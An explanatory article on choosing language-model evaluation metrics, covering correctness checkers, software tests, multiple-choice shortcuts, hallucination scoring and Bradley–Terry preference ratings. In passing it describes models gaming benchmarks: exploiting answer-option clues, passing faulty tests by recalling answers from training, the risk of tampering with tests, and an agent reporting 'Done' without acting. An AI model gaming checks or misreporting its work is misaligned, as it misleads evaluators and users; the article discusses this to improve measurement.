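# Choosing evaluation metrics by task type: correctness scores for verifiable prompts, preference scores for open-ended prompts

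## What a benchmark metric does, and the two kinds of prompt

Researchers evaluate a language model by giving it prompts and scoring its responses. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks together with the rules for scoring them. Buyers use benchmark results to compare products. Developers also use them to choose training data and decide which version to release, as Nathan Lambert points out in his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. A metric is the rule that turns a set of responses into a number or a ranking, and the right metric depends on what the prompts ask for.

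*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups for testing chatbots. One of the prompts is to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 0. A program can find the final number in a response and mark it right or wrong, and anyone who knows algebra will agree with the mark.

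Suppose a bank asks a model to write to a customer whose husband has died, explaining what happens to the couple's joint account. Hundreds of different letters would be acceptable. Some would be kinder than others, or clearer about the paperwork, and two sensible people could disagree about which is best. A program that compared each letter word for word with a reference letter would reject nearly all the good ones.

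Voting suits the letter but not the algebra problem. If two responses both reach the correct answer, 0, a voter can only choose between them on layout or tone. If one reaches 0 in a single line and the other reaches 4 after a page of confident working, some voters will choose the longer, wrong response. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, arguing that preference-based evaluation rewards perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains factual correctness.

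The algebra prompt is verifiable because someone can check the response against a reference answer, a test or a stated condition. The letter is open-ended because many responses are acceptable, they differ in quality, and no check settles which is best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is advice to outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies. It similarly defines open-ended evaluations as ones with many possible correct responses, typically because objective grading criteria are hard to write. The difficulty of writing those criteria matters more than the number of correct responses. Programmers can sort a list of numbers in many ways, but a few test cases will establish whether a given program sorts correctly, so the prompt is verifiable. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026),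 which presents a software framework for grading, defines a task as non-verifiable when nobody can reduce success to exact checks by a program.

A benchmark may well contain both kinds of prompt. A slice is a part of a benchmark whose prompts share a task type and get the same scoring, so the bank might keep one slice of interest calculations and another of letters to customers. On the calculations it needs a checker, which decides whether each response is correct. On the letters it needs a judge, a person or a model who says which of two responses is better, or who rates one on its own. Asking for the better of two responses to the same prompt is a pairwise comparison. A judge may also mark a response against a rubric, a list of criteria that somebody writes in advance. (Does the letter offer condolences before it turns to the forms? Does it name the documents the customer must send?)

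A language model can be either a checker or a judge, which causes some confusion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses a language model on one set of 1,000 questions with written answers to decide whether each answer is equivalent to the reference. The model is a checker in this case, but it would be a judge if the firm asked it which of two answers was better.

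Some developers don't name the roles separately. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for anything that scores part of a model's performance, and sorts graders into code, models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can fail a valid response that doesn't fit the expected pattern. Models handle free-form work better, but they cost more than code and need calibrating against people. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. In the guide's example of a support task, a refund for a frustrated customer, the graders include a check that the refund went through and a rubric that covers whether the agent showed empathy. A single task can therefore have both a verifiable part and an open-ended part.

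The metric also limits what a benchmark can be evidence for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a collection of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The three fit together reasonably well, but the same task and metric would be poor evidence of tact. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they set out to measure.

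### Absolute and relative scores

Accuracy, the share of prompts that a model answers correctly, is an absolute score because it doesn't depend on how other models perform. The textbook author Sebastian Raschka illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. A model that answers 14,000 of 16,000 correctly scores 87.5%. Each question has four options, so a score of about 25% is no better than blind guessing.

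Pairwise comparisons yield a relative score, usually a Bradley–Terry rating, which estimates each model's strength from the record of which model beat which. Arena is a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Its text leaderboard lists one version of Claude Fable 5 at 1506, one of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b at 1317. These ratings imply that voters would split almost evenly between the two Claude models and would usually prefer either one to gpt-oss-20b. But a rating of 1506 doesn't by itself show how many of the model's responses were good.

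The starting point of such a scale is arbitrary, so someone has to pick an anchor. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the website's methods under its earlier name, notes that adding the same constant to every model's rating does not change the predicted chance that one model beats another. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the scale of GDPval-AA v2, its test of professional work, so that human performance sits at 1000. Claude Fable 5 then led with 1818. The new anchor makes the scores easier to read, but they are still comparisons, now with people as well as with other models.

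Preference ratings compare models with one another, so they would not change if every model improved at writing letters by the same amount. Accuracy would show an equal improvement in arithmetic, but only until the models answered every question correctly. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, a survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, reports that scores on GSM8K rose from 74% to 95% within two years. Near 100%, accuracy stops distinguishing good models from better ones, and some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key.

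Chiang and colleagues asked people to vote between pairs of responses, rather than mark each response out of ten, because they doubted that a large crowd would apply one grading standard consistently. Later evidence from the same website suggests that they were right, and that the inconsistency goes beyond differences between voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed in that time. Voters could pick either response, call a tie, or declare both bad. Unlike the other options, "both bad" is an absolute judgment, because it depends on the voter's own standard rather than on how the two responses compare.

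Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share went up in all fourteen pairs that drew plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. But voters didn't change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

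Across the whole site, the absolute verdicts barely reflected a year of progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but "both are bad" votes were 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

The human standard drifted because nothing fixed it, which is a good reason to score letters by comparison. Accuracy on calculations is still trustworthy, since f(2) is 0 in any year. Model judges may drift in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues expected their absolute ratings to fluctuate more than their pairwise choices when evaluators switched judge models.

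Absolute scores tend to go with verifiable prompts and relative scores with open-ended ones, but graders can use a rubric to give a written letter an absolute score, and a website can collect pairwise votes on answers to algebra problems.

### How the split arose

For years, evaluators rarely had to ask which kind of metric to use, because most tests had answer keys. Early language models could continue a text but could not reliably follow an instruction, so evaluators put several solved examples before each question and let the model continue the pattern. Lambert explains that they often compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options instead of reading a response. This method gives the same result every time.

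By 2023 developers were training models to hold a conversation, which changed what people used them for. Users strongly preferred these chat models to the raw models underneath, but Zheng and colleagues found that standard benchmarks such as MMLU could not effectively tell the two apart. They compared LLaMA-13B, a raw model, with Vicuna-13B, their own chat version of it. Both models said that the money supply increases when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked next for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated the point about the money supply three times, while Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs. A multiple-choice test would have covered only the first question and scored the two models equally.

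Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in the spring of 2023 and had gathered more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the site. Because human votes take time and money, Zheng and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 in place of human voters, and the use of model judges then spread quickly.

Correctness scores remained common after preference scores came into use. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review used exact matching for at least some of the scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out commercial leaderboards and later work, but it suggests that the field had not switched to preference scores. According to Lambert, the next wave of tests returned to hard mathematics and programming,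 where answers are easy to check. Developers now put more weight on whole pieces of professional work, and they keep human comparisons for whatever their benchmarks fail to measure.

Some benchmarks don't use judges at all. *LiveBench* (2024) scores every response against an objective answer to avoid the known faults of model judges and crowdsourced human judges. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot handle a request such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii". MT-Bench (2023) included a very similar prompt, which asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii.

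By 2024 the division was plain enough for researchers to put it in a chart. Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether their questions were fixed or live, and by whether the metric relied on ground truth (a known correct answer) or on human preference. Later that year came Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Their paper introduced BenchBuilder, a system that picks challenging prompts out of large collections of user conversations, and Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts that they made with it. Their classification separates the nature of the task from the means of scoring it:

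| Benchmarks | Open-ended tasks? | Scoring | Selection of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, MATH, GPQA (knowledge, mathematics, science) | No | Automatic | Manual |
| *LiveBench*, LiveCodeBench (regularly updated questions) | No | Automatic | Manual |
| MT-Bench, AlpacaEval (chat prompts with a model judge) | Yes | Automatic | Manual |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Yes | Automatic | Automatic |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | Human | Crowd of users |

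The separation is useful because "automatic" had long implied an answer key, and the table shows that it no longer does. MMLU and MT-Bench are both scored without human graders, but MMLU counts correct answers, while MT-Bench relies on a model's judgment of the responses.

Giving each benchmark a single label is a weak point, because one benchmark can contain both verifiable and open-ended prompts. MT-Bench is labeled open-ended, but ten of its 80 questions are mathematics, including the f(2) question, and others test coding and reasoning. Arena-Hard-Auto is also labeled open-ended, but Li and colleagues describe its prompts as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries, and selected them partly for the technical accuracy needed to answer them. Some of those prompts presumably have answers that a checker could confirm. The label that decides the metric therefore has to apply to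 a slice of the benchmark or to the individual prompt.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues urged evaluators to run capability tests and preference tests side by side. To do this, evaluators need to know how each kind of score works, where it misleads, and how to decide which prompts should get which. The last and hardest question is whether the bank can combine a model's 80% on calculations and its rating of 1506 on letters into one meaningful result, since a percentage and a rating don't share a unit or a zero point.

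## How answers are checked for correctness

A checker can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Some checkers recognize only a letter from A to D, while others accept any series of actions that leaves a company's records in the right state. Narrow checkers are easier to build, but they aren't always more accurate.

### Letters, numbers and formulas

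In a multiple-choice test, a short program searches the model's response for a pattern such as "Answer: B" and marks the response right or wrong by comparing the letter with the answer key. Artificial Analysis uses this method to score Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of about 6,000 four-option questions in 16 languages. If the program can't find a letter, it may mark a response wrong even though the response plainly names the right option.

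A bigger problem is that a model can pick the right letter without being able to answer the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Blind guessing gives 10% on MMLU-Pro, but the small model scored 41%, so the extra options seem to have been easy to recognize as wrong.

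Ordinary models may not use such clues as fully. Without the special training, the same small model got 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. A model that is also given the question may answer it directly instead of relying on the clues.

Removing the answer options removes the clues they give, but the checker then needs a reference answer and a program that finds the final answer in a free response. Exact matching compares the two strings, so it rejects "zero" if the reference answer for f(2) is "0". Symbolic matching checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so it accepts 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 alike. Both methods tend to produce false negatives, because a model may use notation that the program can't parse or put its answer somewhere unexpected. They also accept responses that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Some prompts have no reference answer but state a condition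 that a program can check directly, such as a limit of 200 words.

Chandak and colleagues used a symbolic checker to measure how much multiple choice distorts results. They gave the model Qwen2.5-7B difficult competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with and without answer options, and compared the verdicts question by question. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was only 0.26 for multiple choice, and 85% of its errors were false positives.

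They also tried showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the roughly 52% for free responses. But π was only 0.43, so the method credited many of the wrong questions, which the totals alone don't show.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Symbolic matching can't determine whether "the Treaty of Versailles" and "the 1919 peace treaty with Germany" are the same answer. For answers in words, evaluators give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask it whether the response matches the reference. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. Matching is easier than judging correctness without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. On MATH, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion,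 reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged the responses without a reference.

To test ways of checking answers to questions in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses by hand on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They then kept only the questions that made sense without answer options and had a single correct answer. Small models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger recent models did equally well. Models that graded without a reference answer agreed less with the human grader, mostly because they accepted wrong responses. Multiple-choice scores agreed least.

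The comparison slightly favors answer matching because the humans also compared responses with the reference. If a reference was wrong, the humans and the matcher would probably have made the same mistake. Still, the choice of checker made a practical difference. Scores on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20% when models had to write their own answers, and the models' ranking changed. Several small commercial chat models moved up, while some open models that had done well on multiple choice moved down.

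Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it needs a second model. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options. They usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

The method only works if the question has a definite answer. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions, including many in law, psychology and history. More careful wording can make some questions usable. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated question writer that started with a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020.

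The wording of a prompt can't help when the task allows many solutions. If a prompt asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a program can easily check for the loop, but comparing the response with one reference network would be harder and could mark correct answers wrong. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

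More recent models are good at checking replies against reference answers. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 150 saved replies to multiple-choice questions, along with the reference answers, and asked them whether each reply was correct, was incorrect or contained no answer. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the existing labels on 96.7% of the replies, GPT-4.1 mini on 84.0%, and the other thirteen on between 92% and 95.3%. There is no record of who labeled the replies, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The gap between first and second place is only two replies. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed on 95.3% and cost less than 50 cents per thousand judgments in the researchers' pricing test, against about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator with reference answers therefore has little reason to pay for the most expensive checker.

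Li and colleagues tested whether two of the cheaper models would make fewer mistakes if they only copied out the final answer and left the comparison to code. There was no sign of a benefit. Agreement stayed at 87.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 91.3% to 86.0% for JEV, a service that returns a verdict without any text, though the fall could be chance in a sample this small.

The same study suggests that strong models now depend less on a reference than DeepSeek-V3 did in 2025. On 350 pairs of answers to problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GPT-6 Astra picked the better answer 93.1% of the time without a reference, while GPT-4.1 mini, at 64.0%, was not far above the 50% expected by chance. But when the three models tested had to judge whether 200 longer general responses contained invented facts, they agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time. They were also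 confident in these judgments, so their confidence would not have helped identify the errors.

Replacing the checker can shift published scores even when the tested models haven't changed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved three of its tests to a newer grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated a fourth. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. The index averages those four tests with others, so that model must have gained more than 2.7 points on at least one of the four.

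### Tests on code

Evaluators check a program by running it against a set of tests, because correct programs vary too much to compare with a reference. Each test runs part of the model's code and compares the result with the expected one, and the response usually passes only if every test does. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, runs its tests in a separate container from the one the model works in, which makes it harder for a model to tamper with them. If the tests run out of time, the model fails the task.

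SWE-bench, released in 2023, made this kind of checking standard for software engineering. Its tasks are real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. The tests come from the human programmer's fix, and the model can't see them. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the model's changes. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, to show that the model hasn't broken anything else.

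Tests written for one person's fix may reject another person's equally good one. In 2024, OpenAI tried to address this by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keep 500 sound ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems from this set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

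In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs, and models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

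The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model found them hard. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that were not audited. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that did exactly what the descriptions asked may have been unable to earn much of the remaining 19.1 points.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. The faulty tests therefore favored models that had seen the answers in training.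 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the same tasks, and this review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

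Two of the four faults were familiar: tests that were too strict, and descriptions that left out something the tests required. The third was descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behavior. The fourth was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers listed this fourth fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents listed it in 4.1%. These false positives are easy to overlook because developers have little reason to investigate when their model passes.

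The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks are faulty and only 72.6% are sound, so the top model must have passed faulty tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them, or benefited from weak tests, but we can't tell which from the score. Passing even sound tests doesn't establish that a project's maintainers would accept the code, so the research organization METR has asked maintainers directly.

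### The final state of a simulated environment

An agent that handles a customer's request may change records rather than produce an answer. If a bank asks an agent to put a joint account into a widow's name, the agent could report "Done" whether or not it had changed anything. The checker should look at the bank's records, rather than rely on that message, to see whether she is now the only holder, the balance is the same as before, and other customers' accounts are unchanged.

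AutomationBench-AA has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent can use any method to complete a task. When it has finished, code checks the state of the programs against two lists. One contains objectives the agent had to achieve, and the other contains guardrails, which are conditions that were true at the start and had to stay true. Artificial Analysis reports the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent broke a guardrail.

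Checking the final state is the most permissive method, but someone still has to decide in advance which parts of that state matter. If the check leaves out other customers' accounts, an agent that empties one of them will pass. If it requires particular wording in a notes field, an agent that has done everything correctly may fail. Graders that also follow the agent's steps can make further mistakes. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer support at a financial company, because the old grader had misjudged runs in which the agent recovered after something went wrong.

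### Scoring several attempts

Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, so one attempt is a noisy measure. Evaluators use three scores when they run a task more than once:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which evaluators estimate by averaging over all the attempts.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

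Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model always solves the first and solves the second half the time. Its pass@1 is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. With two attempts at each task, it has a 75% chance of solving the second task at least once, so its pass@2 is 87.5%. It has a 25% chance of solving the second task both times, so its pass^2 is 62.5%.

For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. These formulas must be applied to each task before averaging. Squaring the overall 75% would give a pass^2 of about 56%, which is too low because the model's failures are all on one task.

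pass@k suits work where somebody can test the attempts and throw away the failures, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. pass^k is a better guide for the bank, where each failure reaches a customer. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for a test of data analysis and pass@1 for most of its other benchmarks.

### How checker errors change a score

The effect of an imperfect checker is easy to calculate if its error rates are known. Let p be the model's true success rate, FN the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, and FP the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The observed score has two parts, the correct responses that get through and the wrong ones that do:

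observed rate = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct responses (FN) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (FP). A model with a true rate of 60% gets 57 points from correct responses and 4 from wrong ones, so it scores 61%. A model with a true rate of 90% gets 85.5 points from correct responses and 1 from wrong ones, so it scores 86.5%. The checker's errors raise the weaker model's score by 1 point and lower the stronger model's by 3.5, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 25.5.

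Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed rate = FP + p(1 − FN − FP)

If an automatic checker rejects 5% of correct answers (the false negative rate, FN) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (the false positive rate, FP), a model that gets everything wrong scores 10% and a perfect one scores 95%. The difference in true accuracy between any two models is multiplied by 1 − FN − FP, which is 0.85 here. An evaluator can correct the scores by grading a sample of responses by hand to estimate FN and FP, then solving score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP for the true accuracy p.

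Models stay in the right order as long as the checker's error rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%. But the error rates may differ between models. Suppose one model has a true rate of 80% and the error rates above, while another has a true rate of 78% but writes its answers in exactly the format the checker is designed to read, so that only 1% of its correct responses are marked wrong. The first model scores 78.0% and the second 79.4%, so the worse model ranks higher because of its formatting.

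Repeated attempts can magnify checking errors. If a model cannot solve a task at all but the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses at random, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65%. For pass^k, the danger is false negatives. A perfect model would have a pass^5 of only 77% if the checker rejected 5% of its correct responses at random. Faulty software tests, by contrast, tend to reject the same correct solution every time, so running more attempts won't average out the error. The only remedy is to find the faulty tasks and repair or remove them.

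### Guessing and declining to answer

Accuracy scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score, but it can harm the user. If a bereaved customer asks about the deadline for a claim, an invented date could cost her money, whereas "I don't know" would lead her to ask someone who knows.

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge and scores guessing separately. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models can't use search or other tools, and in the original design, described by Jackson and colleagues, they are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British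 thermal units per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response stating that the model doesn't know counts as not attempted.

The benchmark reports three numbers:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

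The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

Under the net score, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering scores an average of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The model therefore gains by guessing rather than declining only when q is above 50%.

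Neither the hallucination rate nor the net score is enough without accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that net score would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. A model can also avoid the penalty by giving a partially correct answer, such as "25" when it has low confidence in 24.8.

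At that time, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but guessed much less, so it had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three models had a net score above zero.

Scores are much higher now, although the current questions are harder. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard on accuracy, with 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon had the best net score, 54, against 46 for Fable 5.1. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came second on accuracy to the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

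In the published results, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and mostly declined the rest. Fable 5.1 ranks about nine points higher on accuracy, but a bank that can pass unanswered questions to its staff might well prefer Carbon because it gives fewer wrong answers.

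A model can also guess less often without knowing less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on an earlier version of the test had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that improvement.

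## How comparisons become preference ratings

Suppose the bank wants to know which of several models writes the best letters to bereaved customers. It gives the same prompt to two models, hides their names and asks somebody which letter is better. One answer means little, but with a few thousand, spread over many prompts and pairs of models, the bank can estimate a rating for every model.

Arena works this way, except that its visitors write the prompts. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard inside a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show two replies side by side, one from the model in use and one from another model. The user picks the left reply, the right reply, "both good" or "both bad", and only then sees the models' names.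 Each comparison adds a row to a table with the first model, the second model and the result, which is 1 if the first model won, 0 if the second won and 0.5 for a tie.

### From a table of wins to a rating

The simplest summary of such a table is each model's share of wins, but a model that met mostly weak opponents could then outrank a better one that met strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, avoids this by estimating every model's strength at once. It assumes that one number, R, describes each model, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

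P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 is a convention from chess. It fixes the size of a point and has no effect on the order of the models.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Claude Fable 5's Arena rating of 1506 is 189 points above gpt-oss-20b's 1317, so the formula predicts that Fable 5 would win about 75% of the votes between them. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, would still win about one vote in four.

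To find the ratings, a computer starts with a guess, uses the formula to work out how probable each recorded vote was, and multiplies those probabilities together. The product is the likelihood, and the best ratings are the ones that make it as large as possible. In practice the computer maximises its logarithm, which is a sum over all the votes:

log-likelihood = Σ [h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

Here h is the recorded result (1, 0 or 0.5) and p is the probability the formula gives to a win for the first model. This is a logistic regression.

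Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 64 of 100 with C. The ratings that best fit these results put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would win 76% of comparisons with C, even though the two have never been compared. Such predictions are useful on a site with hundreds of models, where most pairs are compared rarely or never.

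If A then wins only 60 of 100 comparisons with C, no three ratings can reproduce all three results. The best compromise spaces the models 57 points apart. It predicts win rates of 58% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 66% for A over C, while the observed rates were 64%, 64% and 60%. This could happen if voters judge different pairings on different qualities, perhaps warmth when they compare A with B and clear instructions when they compare A with C. The ratings can't represent this because they place every model on a single scale.

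The method also needs the comparisons to connect all the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a condition that a mathematician proved in 1957. For any division of the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. A model that has won every vote breaks this condition, and it has no best-fitting rating because raising its rating always makes the recorded votes more probable.

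Many people call these numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system, and Arena itself used Elo at first. The two methods share the formula for win rates but use the votes differently. Elo updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K controls how much each vote changes the ratings. If two models start at 1000 and K is 32, a win for A moves them to 1016 and 984. If B wins the next vote, it gains slightly more than 16 points because it had the lower rating, and it ends about 3 points ahead. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead. Bradley–Terry gives them equal ratings in either order, since each has one win.

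Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a chess player who improves with practice. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change between votes, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent rankings as one of the problems with using Elo for language models. The University of Michigan's account of the same research, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), reports that four common ranking methods could give different results from the same votes.

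### Ties, anchors and margins of error

A tie counts as half a win for each side, which pulls ratings together. Suppose model A wins 40 comparisons, model B wins 20 and 40 are ties. A's score is then 60%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points. Without the ties, A's score would be two thirds and the gap would be 120 points. Two leaderboards that treat ties differently can therefore show different gaps for the same pair of models.

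The starting point of the scale is arbitrary because the formula contains only the difference R_B − R_A, so adding 500 to every rating doesn't change the likelihood. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2025) adds constraints to its model to deal with this kind of ambiguity. Scale AI fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. OpenAI's o3 scored 1025 on that scale in September 2025. It has 1079 in a sample table in *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the leaderboard code used by LMArena (now Arena). The 54-point difference doesn't mean that Arena's voters liked o3 more.

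Votes are also a sample, and another few thousand visitors would have produced slightly different ratings. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the old one, with repeats, refits the ratings, and does this many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Arena lists a public model after at least 1,000 votes, usually more. A total of 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points, either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

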